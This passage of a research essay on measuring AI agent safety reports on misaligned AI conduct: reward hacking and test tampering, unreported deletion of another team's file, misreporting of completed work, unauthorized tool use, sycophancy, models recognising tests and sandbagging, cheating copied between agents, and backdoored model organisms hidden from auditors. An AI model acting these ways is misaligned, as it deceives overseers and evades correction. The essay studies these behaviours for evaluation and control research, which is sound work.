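Failures in use are also correlated. Every customer has the same model, so a software update or an unusual kind of invoice can cause the same mistake for thousands of them at once. An average of ten failures a day could mean ten every day, or none for months and then a thousand in an afternoon. Both patterns would meet a standard that limits only the average, though the second could do far more damage.

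### Tasks that do not represent use

A gap in the set of test tasks can matter more than the number of trials. Suppose 1% of real invoices are in a format that the testers left out, and the agent gets 10% of those wrong. It could pass any number of tests and still fail on 0.1% of all invoices, or 10,000 a day if it handles ten million. Use also changes after release, as customers give a trusted agent harder work and some people look for inputs that make it fail.

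In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to assess the design of 445 language model benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from leading conferences. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, choosing tasks because they were easy to get. For example, questions from an exam taken without calculators tend to use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that scores well on them may not do as well with other numbers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models.

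Bean and colleagues also found that about half of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't define them clearly. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures such a quality. Most of the benchmarks in the review were not designed as control tests, but "stays within its authority" is at least as abstract as "reasoning", so people who write control tests can make the same mistakes.

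Researchers can check construct validity with statistics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from a simple model in which each test score combines a hidden quality with error specific to that test:

$$x_i = \lambda_i \theta + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\theta$ is the hidden quality and $\lambda_i$ measures how closely test $i$ tracks it. When all quantities are standardised, two tests of the same quality should have a correlation of $\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If both track the agent's respect for its authority with $\lambda = 0.8$, their scores across models should correlate at 0.64. A correlation near zero would mean that at least one test measures something else. The scores should also correlate less with tests of unrelated qualities. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability,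 so a developer could raise its scores just by building a more capable model.

The check has limited statistical power for frontier models because there are so few to compare. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.64 runs from about 0.28 to 0.84.

### What the tests missed in GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or distressed. According to *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the failure, standard evaluations had looked good and the small share of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. None of the tests used for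 the release decision measured sycophancy.

Running a hundred times as many trials of the same tests would not have helped. The user trial may even have been misleading, since people tend to like flattery. The most useful evidence was the testers' unease, which was not quantified. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process. These tests guard against a repeat of this fault, but OpenAI also committed to giving testers' impressions more weight, which has a better chance of catching faults that nobody has identified yet. A standard could support that commitment by requiring developers to record testers' objections and answer them in writing before release.

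### Reliability from one run to the next

An average score also doesn't show how failures are distributed. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks on average. The first always completes the same 70, so the company can give the other 30 to people. The second has a 70% chance of completing each task, so the company can't rely on it for any of them.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability. These cover whether an agent gives consistent results, whether it copes with small changes in its task or surroundings, whether its failures are predictable, and how severe they are. The researchers tested 14 models on two sets of agent tasks and found that recent large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This weakens the hope that models will automatically become reliable as they become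 more capable, although two sets of tasks can't settle the question for agents in general.

The measures are still new. Readers found a mistake in the formula for consistency in an earlier version of the paper, and a standard that had adopted that formula would have needed correcting within months. The final version presents its account of reliability as a working basis for measurement rather than a formal definition.

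### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Newer models may well do better.

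Developers have also counted how often models mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Anthropic reported a rate of about 13% in transcripts from automated audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the system card (safety report) it published with the model in 2025. Such rates are hard to compare over time because Transluce found that newer models no longer write this recognition into their reasoning as older ones sometimes did. The rate can therefore fall even as models get better at recognizing tests.

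The effect on a test result is easy to express. Let $q$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, $f_T$ its failure rate in those runs, and $f_U$ its failure rate in the rest. The measured rate is

$$q f_T + (1-q) f_U.$$

If the model recognises 80% of the tests and never fails in those, the measured failure rate is only a fifth of $f_U$. Of 1,000 trials without a failure, only 200 would be evidence about the model's behaviour in use, and the upper bound on $f_U$ would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. In practice the testers don't know $q$, the share of tests the model recognises, and counting the tests in which it writes that it is being tested gives only a minimum for $q$.

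The model might recognise every test and act the same way regardless, in which case $f_T$ and $f_U$ are equal and the measurement is sound. Testers therefore need to compare the two rates. They can build tasks from records of real work, vary only the details that suggest a test, and see whether the failure rate changes. A clean result deserves less weight if the model could easily recognise the test, but a failure still counts.

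The second *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested. It warns that models may hide bad intentions or sandbag, which means understating what they can do. Sandbagging particularly threatens capability thresholds, because they require safeguards only if a model shows a given capability.

### Why the worst case found is only a lower bound

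Testers try only a small part of the situations a model can encounter, so the worst behaviour they find is a minimum for how badly the model can behave. More testing can raise that minimum but cannot lower it. Similarly, the best performance they obtain is a minimum for what the model can do.

One verified case shows that a failure is possible, but a search that finds none doesn't rule it out, because the testers might have found one with more effort. The simulation can also limit the harm that testers see. If the test company's bank account contains $1,000, an agent can't lose $1 million, and the testers may record a minor error that would have been a disaster in use. A weak search is therefore more likely to meet a requirement that testers find no severe failure. A better rule would set the minimum tester hours, tools and model access in advance, and would leave a margin for what a better-resourced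 search might find.

Developers can estimate part of what the search missed by extrapolating from the test results. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a certain kind of harmful response. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the largest grew predictably as the number of prompts increased. By extending this trend, they could forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, enough to go from 10,000 trials to ten million daily uses. The forecast works only if the test prompts resemble those in use, so representative tasks are still needed. When they do, developers can learn far more from a clean test this way than from the $3/n$ bound.

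### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before the White House accord, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's results in safety tests. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned an October release and that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. However, it was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had or had not done, and at asking permission before going ahead. It sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

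Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. NPR calls the decision a delay, but Zeff reports that OpenAI is scrapping the release and will work on the safety of later models instead.

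The case shows that tests before release can find a fault serious enough to stop a commercial product. It also shows that a model can become more capable and less controllable at the same time. The reasons may be related, since an agent that rarely gives up may also be less likely to stop and ask.

OpenAI was comparing two models, which is much easier than establishing an absolute failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%, testers need only about 1,100 independent trials of each model. Many weaknesses of the tests also affect both models alike, so they partly cancel out in the comparison. But a model that matches its predecessor may be just as unsafe, and a series of declines in safety, each too small to detect, could add up to a large one.

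The decision also does not show how often such tests miss a fault. An earlier set of tests missed one in GPT-4o, but one success and one failure are not enough to estimate a rate. To judge OpenAI's standard for release, an outsider would need to know the failure rates, their uncertainty, the threshold, and whether OpenAI set that threshold before seeing the results.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

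In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring but not the purpose of the task. The test covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it took such a shortcut, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios set in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

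| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, so a buyer can reasonably conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats much more than GPT-6.2 Astra in situations like these. The order near the top is less certain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give, which is too few runs to distinguish 0.8% from 1.1%.

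The average also doesn't show whether a model's cheating is confined to particular scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as a model that cheated in 0.8% of its runs in every scenario. The first model has a specific fault that the developer may be able to fix or the customer may be able to avoid, but the second might cheat on any task.

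The 0.8% rate does not predict how often the model will cheat in use, so multiplying it by ten million daily tasks does not give a reliable forecast of 80,000 cheats a day. The rate in use could be much lower, because many real tasks offer no shortcut to take. It could also be higher, if the model recognises the scenarios as tests or if real tasks offer temptations that the 25 scenarios lack. A model that scores well on cheating also may not do well on other properties. Google's newest models did worse than the leaders on cheating, but were among the strongest at resisting hostile instructions hidden in the material they read.

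Outside testing of this kind is valuable because most public safety data comes from the developers. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI companies. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant to a ranking with an OpenAI model at the top, though it is not evidence of bias. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so outsiders can check the analysis. They can't repeat the test because Gray Swan keeps the tasks private to prevent developers from training on them. A standard could let a second team repeat the test under supervision, which would keep the tasks private.

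### What a mature science of measurement would supply

The first step would be to agree on test protocols. A protocol for the payment agent would specify the types of invoice and their proportions, the tools and number of attempts, the scoring rules, the version under test, and what testers must do when the agent cheats. Several laboratories would then test the same model separately, and the spread of their results would show how much of a reported difference comes from the laboratory.

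Reports would state uncertainty in a form that decision-makers can use. For example, they would replace "no failures in 1,000 trials" with "a failure rate below about 3%, based on 50 scenarios, for invoices of these types". They would also give the error rate of any judge, the number of versions tested and the evidence on whether the model had recognised the test. Most of the statistical methods needed already exist, so a standard could require such reports soon.

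Showing that tests predict behaviour in use will take longer. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* includes benchmarks that close the gap between tests and use among its priorities for agents. A developer could start by recording, before each release, the failure rate it expects in use and a 95% interval around it. After release, reviewers would measure the actual rate in a random sample of real tasks. If the intervals were well calibrated, about 19 in 20 should contain the measured rate. A single company releases too few models to check this quickly, so several would have to pool their results across many kinds of failure.

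Even imperfect predictions would be useful once someone had measured their error. If agents of a certain type usually failed ten times as often in use as in tests, a standard that allowed one failure in 10,000 in use would have to require no more than one in 100,000 in tests. Showing this would take about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, instead of 30,000.

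## Controlled experiments on how models go wrong and whether auditors can find out

A test can show that a payment agent overpays one invoice in 500, but not whether the agent misreads invoices, copies old mistakes from the payment records, or has learned in training that paying quickly scores well. Each cause needs a different repair. To find the cause, researchers change one thing, keep everything else the same, and see whether the failure rate changes. For example, they could give cleaned-up payment records to a randomly chosen half of the runs. If the failure rate in that half fell to one in 5,000, the old records were causing most of the overpayments.

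Knowing the cause also helps with models that nobody has built yet. Apollo Research studies whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals ("scheming"). Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that it now puts research on causes ahead of evaluations because evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". People who write control standards have the same problem, because most standards will apply to models they never tested.

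### Model organisms

Natural faults are hard to experiment on. They may be rare, and without a full list of a released model's faults, nobody can check whether a tool has found them all. Researchers therefore study models they have trained to have a known fault, called model organisms after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. In 2024, for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the fault.

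That experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a fault of this kind, but not whether ordinary training would produce one. A model organism is a fair stand-in for a model with a natural fault if the experiment would give the same result with either. The results are most likely to differ because of how the organism acquired its fault. Training on a few thousand examples of bad behaviour may leave a shallow habit that is easy to find and remove, while a fault that grew over months of training could be much harder to separate from the model's abilities. The organism should also be about as capable as the models of interest, and about as likely to hide its fault.

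A model organism has to be more realistic to show that an auditing tool is good than to show that it is bad. A tool that misses a crude fault will probably miss a subtle one too, so even a crude organism can rule out a bad tool.

### Reinforcement learning and siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader (often a program) scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developer wants, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, a tendency called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the two kinds of model behave identically, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

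Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. The method has four steps:

1. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style and some other authority, such as users, prefers the opposite.
2. Have an AI write about 4,600 documents on each authority's preference, in forms such as news articles and memos, and train a copy of the model on them.
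3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the style.

Let $R_1$ be the rate of the style when the grader prefers it and users don't, and $R_2$ the rate when the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in log-odds,

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

which is positive when the model sides with the grader. Log-odds are useful here because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. The researchers used documents because a model that reads about the grader's preference in its prompt may suspect a test and act accordingly.

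An earlier version of the experiment with only one authority failed. One model organism, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured a style and adopted it, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply. A model could likewise copy the grader's style because it assumes users want it too. Putting the two authorities in conflict rules out that explanation.

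Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three organisms, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, however, it showed the organism trained to please users slightly favoring the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that organism. Their explanation is plausible, since the original model already favored the grader, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

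They then studied four checkpoints (saved versions) from the reinforcement-learning run that produced the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding styles and two directions. Across 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader, whichever authority the grader was paired with. Preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, though they would probably have grown too if later checkpoints had merely absorbed the documents better. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others.

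A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. With about 300 runs per condition, the rates of broken promises were:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
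|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any documents. So believing that the grader rewards finishing the task hardly changed the model's behaviour, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest. We would expect this if the model already assumed that finishing mattered most. The same pattern appeared in a second honesty test, in which the model had to falsify reports to succeed.

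The experiment gives good evidence that beliefs about the grader caused the late checkpoint's behaviour, because the researchers controlled those beliefs. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the change between checkpoints is weaker, since it comes from a single training run in which many other things changed too. Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, strengthen that evidence, because the only difference between the two versions of each model is the training. Redwood had used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and both models had learned to tamper with the tests. On one style, the average shift towards the grader rose after this training from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, another open model.

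The method is not ready for certifying models. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training at length before it worked reliably, so a result of zero on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the setup failed. But developers need some measure of this kind. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, describes four controlled environments in which models learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only in situations that resembled tests. In some cases the usual performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common.

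### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reward-seeking develops during training, but a model can also start to misbehave after training because of what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, meaning that the design and analysis were fixed in writing before the data came in. The experiments involved 20,111 agents in total, counting each agent once per round it worked.

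Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade working around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. A program flagged submissions that looked like cheating, and AI readers confirmed them without knowing which condition each agent had been in.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced most of the difference to a sentence that only the teams had received, which told them that a submission counted as accepted once it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated.

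Later rounds gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. Further experiments edited one feature of what the agents saw:

| Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat added to the record (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 44% | 96% |
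| One accepted cheat added to the record (GPT-4.1) | 9% | 86% |
| One accepted cheat added to the record (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 17% | 58% |
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |

Agents seem to copy a cheat both because its label looks like permission and because the record contains working code. They copied the same cheat much more often when it was labelled "accepted", but many copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. That reviewer would almost perfectly meet a control standard that requires a monitor to catch cheating. The standard would also need to specify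 what happens to rejected work. Vaid recommends testing the obvious remedy of removing it from the shared record.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem in 70% of cases, against 32% for the comparison group. When a fresh agent took over with the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

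About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and most experiments repeated the same 14 problems six times. This repetition weakens the finding that Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on its cheating rate would be 3.5%. If repeats of the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, the 84 trials are equivalent to only 24 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 12%. The result is therefore consistent with Gray Swan's figure of 4.1% for the same model. In a separate 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The spread of cheating seems real, but the ranking of models seems to depend on the setup.

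### Diffusion of responsibility in AI teams

A team of agents may also do harm without any of them cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine (a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model). In the first task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

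The agents had two goals that no program could meet together. One was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the other was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of

$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1{,}445.$$

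A program that stayed within budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half of the cases, so every run required a choice between safety and cost.

In about 30 runs of each arrangement, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, than for single agents using it. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for two weaker models. In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to weigh limiting misinformation against gaining views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at three points, while teams of the other models did 12 to 17 points worse than single agents. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave, as is testing the team on a different task.

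Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back into the range of single agents. That range included single agents explicitly reminded that they were responsible for safety, so the fix can't have worked only by mentioning safety.

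Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. For each run, they recorded whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the gap to four points, so the behaviours accounted for about 84% of the original gap.

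The 84% figure is less certain than the gap itself. The researchers controlled how the agents were organised, but not whether an agent tested the program or noticed harm, so something else could have affected both these behaviours and the outcome. The AI annotator that read the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, including the share of sepsis cases missed. The researchers told it to record a behaviour only if it could quote evidence, but it may still have searched bad runs differently from good ones. Hiding the outcomes from the annotator would have been an easy improvement. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

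A standard can use the main result before researchers have established the mechanism. If a company deploys a team of agents, its tests should cover that team, with the same roles and division of work. Requiring every team to have a safety lead would be premature, since nobody has tried this fix on models from other developers.

### Why traits spread in training

To predict faults in future models, researchers need a theory of why training makes some traits more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations propose one in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their Trait Selection Decomposition is a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several reinforcement-learning setups.

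A textbook simplification gives the basic idea. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that show a trait, $r_1$ the average reward of those attempts, and $r_0$ the average reward of the rest. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes $p$ by roughly

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0).$$

A trait spreads whenever attempts that show it score better, even if something else earned the reward. If an agent thinks about its grader mostly in long, careful attempts, training that rewards care will also make it think about its grader more often. The speed also depends on how common the trait is at the start. A trait found in half of all attempts spreads about 25 times as fast as an equally rewarded one found in 1% of them. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer dynamic and draws attention to the strategies a model already has when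 reinforcement learning begins.

The framework's most important prediction is that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 100,000 training attempts. If these are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each kind gets 10,000 attempts, which may be enough for the model to learn a habit that works only on that kind. With 1,000 kinds, each gets only 100. In both cases, the model gets to practise a general strategy such as "work out what the grader wants" in all 100,000 attempts.

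An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In the model, reward-seeking that starts out very rare can still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The boundary at which it dominates is nearly straight on a log-log plot, so the variety needed roughly follows a power law in the starting rate. For example, if a starting rate ten times lower requires three times the variety, a rate a hundred times lower requires nine times.

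Developers often broaden training to keep models from picking up narrow bad habits. If the prediction is right, this could replace many narrow habits with a general one that is harder to detect.

The o3 results don't test the prediction, because training just went on for longer. A direct test would start from one model and train copies on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task with the same total computing power, repeating each condition several times. Researchers would then measure how much each copy sides with the grader. The tasks would have to be equally hard and their graders equally easy to exploit, so that only variety differed. If the copies with more varied training sided with the grader no more than the others, that would be evidence against the prediction.

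A recent contest tested how well people can predict the side effects of training. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, describes an experiment that trained models towards or away from each of 24 tendencies and measured how the others changed. Contestants submitted predictions before the data came out. The best outside entry had a correlation of 0.36 with the results, or 0.28 if its blank answers count as predictions of no change. Noise in the data would limit even a perfect theory to about 0.85. Current theories clearly have some predictive power, but they are still far from accurate. The experiment trained models on examples, so the results may differ for reinforcement learning.

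### Reading and changing a model's internal states

All of these experiments infer causes from behaviour. Interpretability research looks for them in the model's internal computations. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called activations. In a small open model such as Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 entries. A common way to find a trait in them is as follows:

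1. Collect texts that show the trait, and similar texts that don't.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average each set and subtract one average from the other. The result, $v$, is a direction in the space of activations.
4. For a new text with activations $h$, calculate the product $v \cdot h$. A high value suggests that the trait is present. Researchers call this detector a probe.
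5. Check the probe on texts that played no part in building it.
6. Intervene by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs, and see whether its behaviour changes. This is called steering.

Without the last step, the probe shows only a correlation. Vaid built such a probe in Llama-3.1-8B to detect statements that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating is permitted), agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without the label scored 0.35. This fits the idea that the label works as permission. But the two confidence intervals overlap, and a probe reading alone can't establish that the internal state caused the cheating.

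In Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, as Højmark and colleagues describe it, researchers used probes and found that the model represented easily exploited training environments differently from others. When the researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. In Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about grading.

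Steering lets researchers change a model's behaviour without fully explaining it. In a podcast summary of the researcher Owain Evans's work, Qureshi makes this point about "persona vectors", which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Turning one up or down changes the behaviour but doesn't reveal everything the model associates with an idea like evil.

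Two other tools need less guesswork about which trait to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, so an auditor can ask it questions. In principle, its answers could reveal a plan that the audited model never writes down. But the oracle can be wrong, and its mistakes are hard to spot when the answers are fluent.

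### Auditing exercises with planted faults

Experiments can also test whether such tools help auditors. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment of this kind at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 flaws in the systems that score models during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a model on documents describing them. They then rewarded the model for exploiting many of these flaws and for not admitting it. The model also exploited flaws it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever these systems score highly.

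Four teams had three days to find the model's fault without being told what it was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the fault using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and careful questioning. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it did not find the fault.

The exercise showed that people who don't know what they are looking for can find a concealed objective, which was not obvious beforehand. It is also often cited as a success for interpretability, but its design can't support that conclusion. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, and searching the data may have been enough. Only four teams took part, and one failed. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the failure would fall on the team with less access.

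AuditBench, a benchmark published by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues in 2026, repeats the exercise on a much larger scale. It has 56 models with 14 kinds of planted fault, including secret political loyalties and excessive deference to users. The models don't disclose these faults when asked. An AI agent acts as the auditor, and the researchers give it different tools to see which ones raise its success rate. Tools that read the model's internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that generate varied prompts and analyze the replies. Some tools that worked well alone barely helped the agent when it had to decide how to use them.

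The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Faults planted through synthetic documents were easier to find than those planted through demonstrations of the behaviour. A tool therefore has no single detection rate, even for planted faults, and the model that Marks and colleagues used may have been relatively easy to audit.

### Whether interpretability can support a standard

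A control standard that relied on interpretability would need a claim like "the auditors looked inside the model and found no hidden objective". At present, such a finding is weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective. Nobody knows what share of a model's relevant computation the tools capture, so the objective may be in a part they miss. The labels given to a model's features are researchers' interpretations. A probe that works on the texts used to check it can fail on unfamiliar ones, and developers who train a model to produce good readings on a probe might only teach it to represent the trait in another way.

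Auditors can still benefit from an incomplete explanation. A feature or an oracle's answer can suggest where to look, and an ordinary experiment can then test the suggestion. This may expose faults that no test was designed to find, though auditors will lose some time to false leads. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an AI system for this kind of work. An auditor would ask whether a model has an objective it wouldn't disclose, and the system would turn the question into a testable criterion and produce data that meets it. Transluce published this as a plan, so there are no results to judge yet.

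The reply is convincing for audits, and it suggests that interpretability should have a limited role in a standard. Positive findings should count once an experiment has confirmed them, but a lack of findings should not count as evidence of safety until auditors know how often they miss problems. Auditors would also need to know how often they raise false alarms. An exercise could measure both rates by giving auditors a mix of models with and without planted faults, and not telling them which are which.

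### Research norms and natural faults

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety research needs stricter rules of evidence than most AI research because it has to show that something bad will not happen. In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. These results are only a rough indication because the sample was small and one person coded it, but the 95% interval for the share of papers with independent verification has an upper limit of 28%.

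The 2026 experiments meet some of these norms better than others. Vaid's preregistration fixed sample sizes, analyses and predicted ranges in advance, which rules out choosing an analysis for its results. However, the protocols are in the project's own repository, and outsiders can't inspect them until the article is published. Anyone with ordinary paid access could repeat the work, at least until the developers retire the models. Srinivasan and colleagues have released their code, so other groups can try the safety lead on other models. The o3 study is the hardest to replicate because only OpenAI has the checkpoints.

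Adversarial testing would be especially valuable for measures of reward-seeking. Redwood's two models were a step towards this because Højmark and colleagues had no part in training them, but the researchers did know which versions had learned to cheat. In a harder trial, an outside group would send the researchers a mix of unlabelled models, including some built to seek reward without being detected, and the researchers would have to identify the reward-seekers.

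The evidence is thinnest on whether results from planted faults carry over to natural ones. Vaid's results suggest that they may not. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Testing only the experimenters' cheats would have made the problem look much smaller than it was. Some researchers reduce the gap by letting the fault develop more naturally. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it in real production environments. The model learned to cheat there and also developed other bad behaviour that nobody had trained.

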